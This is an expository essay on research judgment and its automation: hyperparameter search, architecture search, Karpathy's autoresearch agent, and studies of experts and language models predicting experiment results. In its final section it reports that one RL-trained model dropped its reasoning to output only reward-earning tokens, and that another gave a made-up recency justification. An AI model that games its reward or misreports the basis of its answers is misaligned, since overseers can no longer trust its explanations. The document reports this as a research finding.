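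*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, tests whether agents can reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It groups the papers by what was released with them. Where code, data and trained weights were all available, the best of four agents reproduced 41% of the papers. The best rate fell to 27% where the weights were missing and the agent had to train the network itself, and to 15% where there was no code. The four agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. Claude, GPT and Gemini models were left out because of their cost, so the best available systems may well do better.

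The fall from 41% to 15% may partly reflect missing tacit knowledge, but the agents also failed on most of the papers whose authors had released everything, so missing information can't be the whole problem. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part before spending compute on it. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average. An experienced researcher would rarely skip such a check, but anyone can write down the rule "test each part against a published number".

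Comparing these rates with Raff's 64% would be unfair to the agents. He chose papers that interested him, many of which covered well-known methods with lecture notes available, and one of his successes took four and a half years of intermittent work. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test people on their tasks. They also could not tell whether errors or differences in hardware and random starting weights caused the 76 runs that followed the method faithfully to miss the target number.

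Rebuilding a finished method is also a different skill from deciding what to try next. A reader can implement gated networks perfectly from Shazeer's paper without learning what made him think of testing gates. Papers include few of the decisions from which someone could learn to choose experiments.

### How researchers acquire judgment

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher (he studies what happens inside trained networks), thinks research taste is mostly learned, much as a network learns from examples, and is hard to learn because examples are scarce. A researcher may find out within days whether she designed a small experiment well, but may wait months or years to learn whether she chose a good problem.

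Nanda advises researchers to get more out of each example. Before running an experiment, a researcher should write down what she expects, and if her prediction was wrong, work out why afterwards. She can also guess a mentor's answer before asking a question, and a paper's results before reading them. Nanda also warns that people usually become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are correct.

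Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, treats taste as something like a stock of capital. A person or team builds it up by observing experiments, and loses it through forgetting and because the field moves on to problems where the old lessons no longer apply. He describes the model in words, but the simplest equation for it would be

d*T*/d*t* = *aE* − δ*T*

where *T* is the stock of taste, *E* is the number of experiments observed per month, *a* is how much the observer learns from each, and δ is the fraction of the stock lost per month. The stock levels off at *aE*/δ. A researcher can therefore raise her long-run level by seeing more experiments or by learning more from each one, which is what Nanda's exercises are for. If δ were 5% a month and she stopped seeing experiments altogether, half her taste would be gone in about 14 months.

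In this model, the experiments that train the researcher use compute, as do those that produce discoveries, and hiring more people does not improve taste unless the team also learns more from each experiment. Forecasters of automated research often treat judgment as a multiplier on compute for related reasons. Sourbut offers the model as reasoned opinion. Nobody has measured *a* or δ, and the real relationship may be more complex.

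Both accounts explain how a researcher could acquire good judgment, but not when she should trust it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed that question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was often excellent. They agreed that intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to have real patterns to learn and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

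Someone who trains small networks every day meets these conditions fairly well for some decisions. She might see a thousand results a year, mostly from similar designs trained with the same algorithm, and she soon finds out if a learning rate was too high. Someone who chooses research directions may see two outcomes a year, and each depends on the team's skill and budget as well as the idea. The same person often makes both kinds of decision. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that professionals can have expertise in some parts of their work and not in others, and may not know which parts are which.

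Nanda's exercises mainly improve the feedback. Guessing a mentor's answers is quick practice, but it teaches the student to predict the mentor, including the mentor's mistakes. No exercise can make the field more regular. Sourbut's loss term matters here because, if popular designs and training algorithms change every couple of years, the patterns may stop holding before anyone has seen enough cases to learn them.

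Raff's records offer a weak test of whether practice helps. He might have expected to get better at the slow and varied task of implementing papers between 2012 and 2017, but the year in which he first attempted a paper had no significant relationship with success. The test is weak because he may have moved on to harder papers as he improved, and because implementing a method calls for different skills from choosing one.

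### The missing failures

A program that learns to judge experiments also needs examples, but published outcomes rarely include the dropped ideas that Khosrowi noted are missing from the literature. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay in an investment firm's newsletter, argues that this discarded trial and error is the likeliest source of training data for taste. It describes a Cambridge genome-editing group that now records its discussions as a branching graph, including the branches people quietly stop pursuing.

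Asking scientists to publish their failures has not worked well. The *Journal of Negative Results in Biomedicine* opened in 2002 and closed in 2017 after publishing about 200 papers. Its publisher said other journals now accept such results. Air Street Press thinks hardly anyone wants to write them up, because they count for little in a scientist's career.

Machine learning laboratories are in a better position because training software can record the settings, the error at each step and the final score of every run, including runs that are never published. Researchers also often discuss their work in writing. Anthropic could test its models on 129 decision points from real working sessions because its researchers use a coding tool that records sessions by default.

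However, a record of a failed run does not show why the run failed. The idea may have been bad, the learning rate may have been wrong for it, or the program may have had a bug. The failed training run in Rahimi and Recht's talk turned out to have a bug, and a model trained on a log that marked it only as a failure would have learned to rate a good network as bad.

Logs also lack results for experiments that nobody ran. If a laboratory considers five experiments and runs one, it learns only that one's outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A program trained on the log can learn to imitate the laboratory's choices, but not to judge whether they were good. It may even learn a local constraint as if it were a general rule. Air Street Press gives the example of a laboratory that never used a certain kind of microscopy because it did not own the microscope.

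The essay's remedy is to write down the options, expected results and reasons before each decision, and sometimes to run the second choice as well. In the imaginary list of 1,000 candidates, the judge who passed 70% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones left 790 off her shortlist, including 6 good ones. If she used 5 of her 50 runs on randomly chosen rejects, she would lose only about 0.3 successes on average, but she would need about 130 such runs to find one good idea she had missed. Running her second choices instead would probably produce more successes, since she already thinks well of them, but the log would still contain no results for the ideas she dismissed at a glance.

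## Hand tuning against automatic search

Hyperparameter tuning is a convenient test of an expert's intuition because a program can try other values of the settings a researcher tunes by hand, and anyone can compare the two scores. Researchers also used to regard tuning as a craft, and *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) called it a "black art" that often requires expert experience and "unwritten rules of thumb". Since about 2011, programs have mostly done better than researchers tuning by hand. How much this counts against intuition depends on who chose the options the programs searched.

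### Random trials against a grid

In grid search, the simplest automatic method, a researcher lists a few values for each setting and a program tries every combination. Random search draws a value for each setting at random from a range. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explained why random search usually does better. Suppose there are two settings to tune and time for nine runs, but only one setting, the learning rate, affects the score. A three-by-three grid tries just three learning rates, three times each, while random search tries nine different ones.

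Real networks resembled this example. Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven settings of a simple network on eight small image data sets and found that only one to four mattered much on each data set. The learning rate always mattered, but which other settings mattered varied, so no single small grid would have suited every data set. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat grid searches from an earlier study that averaged 100 trials each.

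Practitioners often quote a rule that 60 random trials are enough. If 5% of the search space counts as good, one random trial misses that part with probability 0.95, and 60 independent trials all miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁰. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

Bergstra and Bengio used the same formula with a target of 1%, which requires about 300 trials for the same confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of settings, which helps to explain why random search works well when there are many. But a trial that meets the 5% target is only in the best 5% of the space that somebody chose to search, and everything in that 5% could still be mediocre.

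Random search did less well against experienced people than against grids. In 2007, Bergstra, Bengio and three colleagues tuned deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, by hand with some help from small grids. The largest networks had 32 settings, and the researchers tried an average of 41 combinations per data set. Random search with 128 trials later found a better network on one of the eight data sets, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The researchers did slightly better with about a third as many trials, although they could carry lessons from one data set to the next. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) also describes people as "very efficient" when only a few trials are possible.

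Some of the advantage of hand tuning probably had little to do with intuition, though. People could look at each result before choosing the next trial, while random search doesn't use its results until the end. Bergstra and Bengio thought this was why hand tuning did better on the larger networks. A program can also use earlier results to choose its next trial.

### An optimizer that learns from its trials

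Snoek and his colleagues used a method called Bayesian optimization. After each trial, the program fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any untried combination of settings, the model gives a predicted error μ and an uncertainty σ, which is small close to combinations already tried. The program then calculates the expected improvement over *b*, the lowest error so far:

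EI = σ[γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)], where γ = (*b* − μ)/σ

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard normal variable. Suppose the best error so far is 18%. One candidate is close to the current best settings, with a predicted error of 17.8% and an uncertainty of 0.2, so its expected improvement is about 0.22 points. Another is in a barely explored region, with a predicted error of 18.5% and an uncertainty of 2. Its expected improvement is about 0.57 points, so the program tries it first, even though its predicted error is higher. An experienced tuner may also sense when to leave a promising area and try something unfamiliar, but the program uses a short formula to decide.

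Snoek and colleagues tested the method on a network that Alex Krizhevsky had designed and carefully tuned for CIFAR-10, a standard test that involves sorting small photographs into ten classes. His settings gave an error of 18%, which matched the best published result at the time. The optimizer adjusted nine settings, including the learning rate and the length of training, and reduced the error to 14.98%. The learning rate it found was about a hundred times smaller than Krizhevsky's, and the penalty on large weights was about ten times weaker in the second layer than in the first. Someone adjusting familiar values a little at a time would probably not have tried that combination.

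The exact margin is doubtful. *Hyperband* (2016), which introduced a faster form of random search, reports that its authors could not reproduce the 14.98% even after Snoek's team sent them the winning settings. Their own method reached 17.0%, so a program still beat the expert, but by one point instead of three. Snoek's team also did not report how many combinations Krizhevsky tried, so the comparison doesn't show whether the expert or the program made better use of each run.

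*Making a Science of Model Search* (2012) reports a result more favorable to the experts. Its program started with wide ranges of settings for a different CIFAR-10 classifier and searched them using TPE, a method that also learns from its earlier trials. In about 24 hours on six graphics processors (GPUs), the program matched the work of "a skilled and motivated domain expert", and its best settings were very similar to the expert's. This suggests that the expert's intuition was sound, but also that a day of computing could replace it.

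### The people who drew up the search space

A defender of hidden intuition can reply that both programs relied on earlier human choices. Krizhevsky had designed the network that the optimizer tuned, and people had chosen the settings and ranges for each search. Bergstra and Bengio themselves wrote that manual search helps researchers find promising regions and develop the intuition they need to choose a grid's values. On this view, experts do most of their pruning before the automatic search begins.

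Choosing good ranges can save many trials. Suppose an expert has halved the range of each of ten settings, discarding only bad values, and 5% of the narrowed space is good. The original space was 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times bigger, so random search would have needed about 61,000 trials there instead of 60. But an expert saves less if only a few settings matter, as Bergstra and Bengio found. If only three of the ten affect the score, her choices for the other seven made no difference, and about 480 trials would have been enough in the original space.

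Bergstra and Bengio's experiments show both the benefit and the drawback of a narrow search space. On the easiest data set, the best settings took up about a quarter to an eighth of the space, so whoever chose the ranges had nearly solved the problem. When Bergstra and Bengio added several ways to preprocess the images, random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the old grids consistently. With 64 trials or more, however, it found better results in the larger space, because whoever chose the narrow one had excluded some good options along with the bad.

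Stronger evidence for the reply comes from neural architecture search, in which a program chooses the design of a network as well as its settings. Early methods took a great deal of computing time, and one search for an image network used 2,000 GPU-days. To test how much the elaborate methods added, Li and Talwalkar drew designs at random from the search spaces of DARTS, a leading method (*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, 2019).

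One of these spaces held designs for the repeating unit of a language model. The unit has eight nodes, and each takes its input from any earlier point in the unit and applies one of four operations: tanh, ReLU, sigmoid or no change. That allows 8! × 4⁸ designs, or about 2.6 billion. The other space was for image networks, and its options included two sizes of convolution (a small filter that slides across the image) and two ways of averaging or pooling nearby values.

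Li and Talwalkar could not fully train thousands of designs, so they used two shortcuts. In one, they trained many random designs briefly and continued training only the best quarter at each stage. In the other, they trained a single set of weights shared by all the designs, used it to score thousands of random designs, and then trained the best ones from scratch. The language scores below are perplexities, roughly the number of equally likely words the model would have to choose between. Lower is better in both columns.

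| Method | Language (perplexity) | Images (% error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, earlier comparison | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search, stopping poor designs early | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| The same, with repeat runs | 56.5 (second run) | 2.92 (mean of six) |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| A leading hand-designed network | 54.4 | 2.56 |

Random search with shared weights came close to DARTS on both tasks, and was slightly ahead in one of the two language runs. Random search had looked much worse in the earlier comparison because that comparison tried only 8 language designs and 24 image designs. Li and Talwalkar adjusted their method by hand over several rounds, changing the batch size and the size of the network, so their random search involved some judgment. The hand-designed networks did best, although the image one had several times as many weights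 as the networks it was compared with.

If random choice does nearly as well as an elaborate search, most of the useful knowledge was probably already in the search space or the training procedure. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends checking this by training one randomly chosen design, whose expected score is the average for the whole space. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) did this for the DARTS image space and found that the average design performs extremely well, and that the training method matters more than the choice among these designs.

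A good search space need not contain tacit knowledge, though. The list of operations is written down, and most of them came from published papers, so a beginner could copy it. The judgment about which operations to include may still be tacit. The high average could also mean that the problem is easy and almost any sensible arrangement of convolutions would work.

This reading would be less plausible if random search did equally well in a much larger space that nobody had pruned. The evidence so far suggests that it doesn't. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, reports that random search is strong in highly engineered spaces but does poorly in large, diverse ones. The reading would also be less plausible if a novice's list of operations gave results as good as an expert's, because the expertise would then have added nothing. Someone could test this by having novices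 and experts each draw up a space, then running the same random search in all of them.

The search method still matters somewhat. In *NAS-FAS* (2020), a study of programs that detect faked faces, an automatic method beat random sampling in all four search spaces. But the choice of space had a large effect, and even the worst networks did reasonably well in the spaces built on one specially designed operation.

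### Karpathy's overnight agent

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small project in which a language model improves the code that trains another language model. According to the project's introduction (Karpathy, 2026), the agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the score improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. The person does not edit the code but writes a file of instructions for the agent in ordinary language.

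The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. Lower is better, and scores stay comparable if the agent changes the model's vocabulary. Garry's List points out that the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

According to VibeCodeHQ, Karpathy's agent tried 83 changes and kept 15 in a run on a single GPU, and tried 276 and kept 29 in a run on eight GPUs. The single-GPU improvements came from batch size, the learning rate schedule, the number of layers, and a parameter affecting how the model represents word positions. That run started at 0.9979. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* that Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials, an improvement of about 2%.

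Karpathy also ran the agent for two days on nanochat, the larger training program he had based the project on. According to Data Science Dojo, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 improvements, which together shortened the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

Karpathy had spent months tuning this code by hand. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent found fine adjustments he had overlooked, some of which affected one another. Someone who changes one setting at a time can easily miss such interactions, because two changes may help together when neither helps alone. Karpathy concluded that researchers at the major laboratories trust their own intuition too much and should remove themselves "as the bottleneck" wherever an objective score exists. But he did not expect the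 gains to carry over smoothly to goals that are hard to measure, saying that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

His experience is good evidence that months of expert tuning can miss useful improvements, but weaker evidence that his intuition was poor. Nobody counted the experiments he ran himself, and nobody ran the agent on code tuned by a novice, where there might have been far more left to find.

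The agent's own guesses were usually wrong too, as about 680 of the 700 changes it tried in the two-day run did not help. This hardly mattered when each experiment took minutes, but 700 week-long experiments would take a single machine more than 13 years. Someone choosing among experiments that long still has to reject most ideas without trying them. Karpathy's result therefore counts most against intuition about small, quick experiments, where people get the fastest feedback and might have expected their intuition to be best.

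### What Karpathy still decided

The agent could edit only one of the project's three files. It could not install new software or change how the program loads the data or calculates the score (techntrek, 2026). Karpathy had set these limits beforehand and had written the code the agent started from.

Ferreira and colleagues tested how much the language model contributed to the gain. They gave nine search methods 24 hours of training time each on Karpathy's task, starting from his settings, and repeated every search three times. Some methods could change only 14 settings within fixed ranges, while the code-editing agents could rewrite the training code. CMA-ES, in the last row, is a search program that learns which combinations of settings tend to do well.

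| Search method | Could change | Best score (mean) | Runs that exceeded memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's settings, no search | – | 0.991 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | Training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | Training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
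| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

TPE, the method that had matched an expert in 2012, has no built-in knowledge of language models, yet it did as well as an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time. The difference between their results was much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. An automatic search could therefore improve on Karpathy's tuning by about as much as the agent did, without the knowledge a language model gains from papers and code.

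Random search did much worse, although it made about 570 trials per repeat. Bergstra and Bengio's formula gives a better than 99% chance that at least one of that many trials lands in the best 1% of the space. The really good settings must have occupied much less than 1%, and TPE could find them because it used earlier failures to choose later trials.

A little input from a language model still helped. The best method let CMA-ES choose most trials but had Claude Opus 4.6 review its proposal on about 30% of them. In a run with a different language model, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61. The language model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to a kind of attention that uses less memory. The resulting trial set a new best score. Giving the language model more control did not always help. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the choices, the score was 0.9902, barely better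 than with Karpathy's settings.

All these searches still relied on Karpathy's script. Ferreira and colleagues picked the 14 settings automatically, by collecting every constant in the script whose name was in capital letters and whose value was a plain number or piece of text. The selection therefore depended on which values Karpathy had made named constants. They chose the ranges by hand, each including his value. For one of the learning rates, he had used 0.04 and they allowed 0.005 to 0.2. The comparison covers one task and one small model, and it cannot show how well the methods would have done with a worse script.

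Language models may be able to do some of the work of drawing up the options. Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, had two agents design experiments for spotting collisions in dashcam videos, choosing among 108,000 combinations of components and training options. After 50 trials, the agents' best score was 0.985, against 0.965 for combinations drawn at random from the full range of options. But random draws from the experiments the agents had designed reached 0.988. As in the DARTS spaces, random choice worked well when the list of options was good.

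This evidence calls for caution because Li tested his own tool, and people had still supplied the components it could choose from. His paper also lists 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for 50 trials.

Researchers can also write their judgment into an agent's instructions. In their version of Karpathy's agent, Ferreira and colleagues told the language model to prefer a small improvement from deleting code to a larger one from adding complexity. Many researchers would call this preference taste, but an agent can follow the written rule without having any taste of its own. Rahimi had asked experts for roughly this kind of advice in 2017, though he wanted simple experiments to support it.

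The choice of score is harder to automate. Karpathy decided that five minutes of training on a small model would predict longer runs well enough, and a change that helps only after hours of training would have failed his test. His guess seems to have been right for the changes from the two-day run, since they also shortened full training. He could also rely on bits per byte because researchers already had good reason to think that models that predict text better are generally more useful. On an open research question, somebody must first decide what counts as progress, and researchers have since begun to test whether agents can do that too.

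## Predicting an experiment's result before running it

A researcher who discards experiments without running them is predicting their results. If her intuition is real, she should do better than chance when someone describes two ideas and asks which will score higher. Researchers have recently tested experts and language models this way. The experts and models answer before they see the results, and both their correct and incorrect predictions are counted.

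### Forty-five pairs of ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 researchers with a trained language model. Each question gave a research goal and two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The researchers and the model had to predict which idea did better on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores.

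Wen and colleagues took the ideas from papers at major AI conferences. A language model extracted the results from each paper and summarized each idea without them. Papers tend to describe rival methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so they based each rival's summary on the paper that introduced it. They paired ideas only if the same paper compared them, because two papers may use different data or settings. They counted an idea as the winner if it did better on more of the benchmarks, and they dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

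This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking. The training data for the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended on June 1, 2024. Every test pair included at least one idea that appeared after that date, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

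Wen and colleagues' system first searched for related papers from before that date and summarized them. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the 6,000 pairs then picked the winner. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without this fine-tuning scored 42.0% with no search, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers.

The experts worked in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle text. Five experts judged the pairs on each of five topics, and 68% of all the experts had published on their topic. They spent an average of 9.1 minutes per pair and produced 222 usable judgments.

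| Judge | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system, full test | 1,585 | 77% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts as a group did no better than chance. They often favored ideas with a lot of mathematics that turned out not to work, while the system mostly did not. Taken at face value, this counts against the view that intuition guides the field, since the experts were judging ideas in their own specialties.

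### What 45 pairs can establish

The experts' majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs and the system on 29. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), about 7 percentage points here, and a 95% interval is roughly two standard errors either side. The experts' true accuracy could be from about 34% to 63%, and the system's from about 50% to 78%. An expert accuracy of 60% would be quite useful, and this test could easily have missed it.

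Because the system and the experts judged the same pairs, they should be compared on the pairs where they disagreed, and overlapping intervals do not show that they are equally good. If the system got seven pairs right that the experts got wrong, and the experts never beat it, equally good judges would split their disagreements that unevenly only about 1.6% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, the system would have been right on about 15 of the disagreements and the experts on about 8, and equally good judges would differ by that much about 21% of the time. Both cases produce the same scores, 22 for the experts and 29 for the system. Wen and colleagues do not report the split, so a reader can't tell how strong the evidence is that the system beat the experts on these pairs.

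If each expert were right 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five would be right about 68% of the time, which is above the experts' interval. So either the individual experts were right less than 60% of the time, or they tended to make the same mistakes.

The experts do not seem to have agreed on much, though. Individual judgments matched the majority on the same pair 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their own majority 68.75% of the time. The experts' judgments therefore show very little sign of a shared feel for which ideas will work.

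The 60.0% for the best experts gives no reason to think they had any special skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them using the same pairs. Each topic had nine pairs on average. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 6.2 right on average, or 69%, which is higher than the real experts' score.

The scoring rule also differed between people and models. Language models often change their answer when the same two ideas appear in the opposite order, so Wen and colleagues gave the model every pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if it picked the winner both times. A model that guesses at random, independently each time, would be correct on 25% of pairs, while an expert who guesses at random once per pair would be correct on 50%.

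This makes the untrained models look worse than they were. GPT-4.1 with the search program but no fine-tuning scored 51.9%. Wen and colleagues describe that as no better than random guessing, but independent guesses would score only about half as much. The model's average accuracy on a single order must lie between 51.9%, if it never changed its answer between the two orders, and 76%, if it changed its answer on every pair it failed. The trained system's 64.4% would also stay the same or rise under the experts' rule. So if the comparison with the experts was unfair, it was unfair to the system.

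### Nine minutes with a summary

The experts in this test had only the summaries and their general knowledge of the field. A researcher choosing her own next run knows far more, including how earlier changes affected the network and which parts of the code are fragile, and she may have recently seen a similar idea fail. Researchers also seldom get prompt feedback on comparisons like those in the test, and Kahneman and Klein considered such feedback necessary for reliable intuition.

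Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much project knowledge helps a language model predict experiment results. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research setups, including training small language models and tuning the software that runs them. A model predicted how much each change would improve the score. They then compared the predicted and actual rankings of the changes using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

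The correlation averaged 0.51 over five of the setups when Claude Opus 5 had only a description of the setup and the change, and 0.77 when it also had records of earlier experiments in the same setup. Records improved predictions more than a better model or more reasoning effort did. In one setup, the worst of 13 language models ranked changes slightly better with records (0.64) than the best did without them (0.62). Raising a model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at low effort improved it to 0.89.

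If people gain nearly as much from their own records, a test without any project history could make an expert with good judgment look like someone who is guessing. Nobody has run this comparison on people, so this is speculative. The result also suggests that much of intuition may be memory of similar runs, which a laboratory could keep in a log.

Such memory can mislead a researcher who changes projects. Wang and colleagues tested a variant of the Muon training algorithm on nanochat, Karpathy's training program. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, so a simple statistical method that looks up similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant worsened the score by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, which had the description of nanochat but no records of past experiments, predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

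### What publication does to the test

Both ideas in each of the main test's pairs came from papers, so somebody had already thought them worth trying. The test therefore leaves out the ideas that good judgment rejects at a glance, which can lower a judge's measured accuracy. The imaginary judge passes 70% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. Given one good and one bad candidate from the full list of 1,000, she passes only the good one 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). Another 38% of the time she passes both or rejects both and has to guess at random, so overall she picks the good one in 75% of pairs. If both candidates come from her shortlist, she has already passed both, and her accuracy falls to 50%.

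Experts may therefore still be good at ruling out bad ideas, but the result counts against the stronger claim that they can intuit which of two published ideas will work better.

Using published results can also make the test too easy. Authors usually publish a new method only if it beats the older ones in their tables, so a judge who recognizes the new method will often be right without assessing it. Authors may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the label partly reflects who did the tuning, and a model could learn to predict what authors report instead of what works.

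Wen and colleagues tested for some of these shortcuts. Their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make it more likely to choose them. They also had a language model propose differences between the ideas the system preferred and those it rejected, such as more mathematics or a narrower purpose, and kept 289 of them. On average, the system was 81.3% accurate when the difference favored the real winner and 68.5% accurate when it did not. This suggests that the system relied on superficial cues to some extent but could often pick the winner without them.

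Using unpublished ideas avoids most of the selection. Wen and colleagues took 35 ideas from an earlier study, in which a language model had proposed half the ideas and NLP researchers the other half. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Pairing each idea with its baseline and removing ties left 33 pairs, and the system correctly predicted which of the two would perform better in 21 of them.

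The 95% interval for 21 correct predictions out of 33 is about 47% to 78%, so the result is encouraging but consistent with guessing. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the new idea beat its baseline. If it lost 21 times, always predicting a loss would have scored just as well. Experts did not judge these pairs either, so there is no human score for the fairest version of the test.

### A small model trained on leaderboards

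In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked published methods on leaderboards. Each of their 11,488 pairs compares two ideas on a single benchmark, so an idea can win on one benchmark and lose on another. They kept 869 pairs for testing and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on the rest. They also counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders of presentation, and they state that guessing scores about 25%.

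| Model | NLP test | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on winners alone | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on 170 explanations | 37.5% | 29.3% |
| The same, after rewards for correct answers | 71.35% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5, untrained, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The small, 8-billion-parameter model started at chance and ended well ahead of GPT-5, a far more capable model. Wen and colleagues had suspected that a model needs up-to-date knowledge and strong general abilities to learn this task, because fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on their pairs raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%. The small model's success makes their explanation less likely.

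It is less clear what the model learned. Mule and colleagues split the ideas at random within each period, so the model trained on other ideas from the same years and often the same leaderboards. It could have learned which kinds of methods rank high on a given leaderboard. That is useful, but easier to learn than how to predict the performance of methods nobody has tried.

Always picking the newer idea, and guessing when both were from the same year, would score about 67% on this test, which is more than GPT-5 scored. The newer idea won in 55% of the test pairs, the older one won in 21%, and the remaining 23% were from the same year. Mule and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions, but an idea's period can often be inferred from its method. The model trained on winners scored 84.9% when the newer idea won and 69.7% when the older one did. On the same-year pairs, where dates can't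 help, it scored 65.4%, which is probably the best estimate of its judgment and is still clearly better than chance.

The model's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. It scored 45.7% there, which is better than guessing independently each time but worse than the 50% expected from tossing one coin per pair and keeping that answer. On Wen and colleagues' test set, it scored 63.4% and the best of the versions trained to reason scored 67.5%, compared with 77% for the system built for that test. Some of the skill carried over to new ideas and fields, but much of it seems specific to the leaderboards it was learned from.

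### Labels taught more than explanations

These models learned from measured results, whereas models trained on citations learn what other researchers valued. In both studies, a model learned more from only the winner's name than from an explanation of why it won. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on winners alone, and it reached 77.0%. When they trained it on its own explanations, keeping only those that had led to the right answer, it scored 48.0%, slightly worse than with no training. In the study by Mule and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 37.5% after training on explanations from papers and 25.5% after training on explanations that GPT-5 had written for 1,369 pairs.

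The explanations in these experiments had ordinary faults, so the results may not show that research judgment is tacit and that putting it into words destroys it.

When there are only two possible answers, a random explanation leads to the right one half the time. Keeping only the explanations that led to the right answer therefore still leaves many bad ones, particularly if the model that wrote them was not good at the task. The same filter works much better in mathematics, where a faulty derivation rarely produces the correct number. The explanations in papers have a different problem, because authors write them after seeing the results. Ioffe and Szegedy's account of batch normalization would have looked like an excellent explanation of why their network won, but it was probably wrong.

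Mule and colleagues also found explanations in papers for only 170 training pairs, compared with more than 10,000 pairs with a known winner. When a model is trained to imitate a paragraph of argument followed by a one-word answer, most of the training goes toward writing the argument rather than choosing the answer.

Mule and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model gained 3 points for a right answer, lost 3 for a wrong one, and gained or lost up to 1 for format. The version trained on explanations from papers improved from 37.5% to 71.35% accuracy, and the reasons it gave stayed coherent. Training on explanations therefore didn't prevent the model from learning, but it learned mainly from data on which option won.

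Giving reasons also seems to have been largely optional for predicting results. A model trained with reinforcement learning from the start scored 72.7%, even though partway through training it stopped producing reasons and output only the nine tokens (short pieces of text) needed for the reward. Another version's reasons got shorter until they stated only that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions had no dates. A model can evidently learn to predict without learning to explain, as Ylikoski observed of people.

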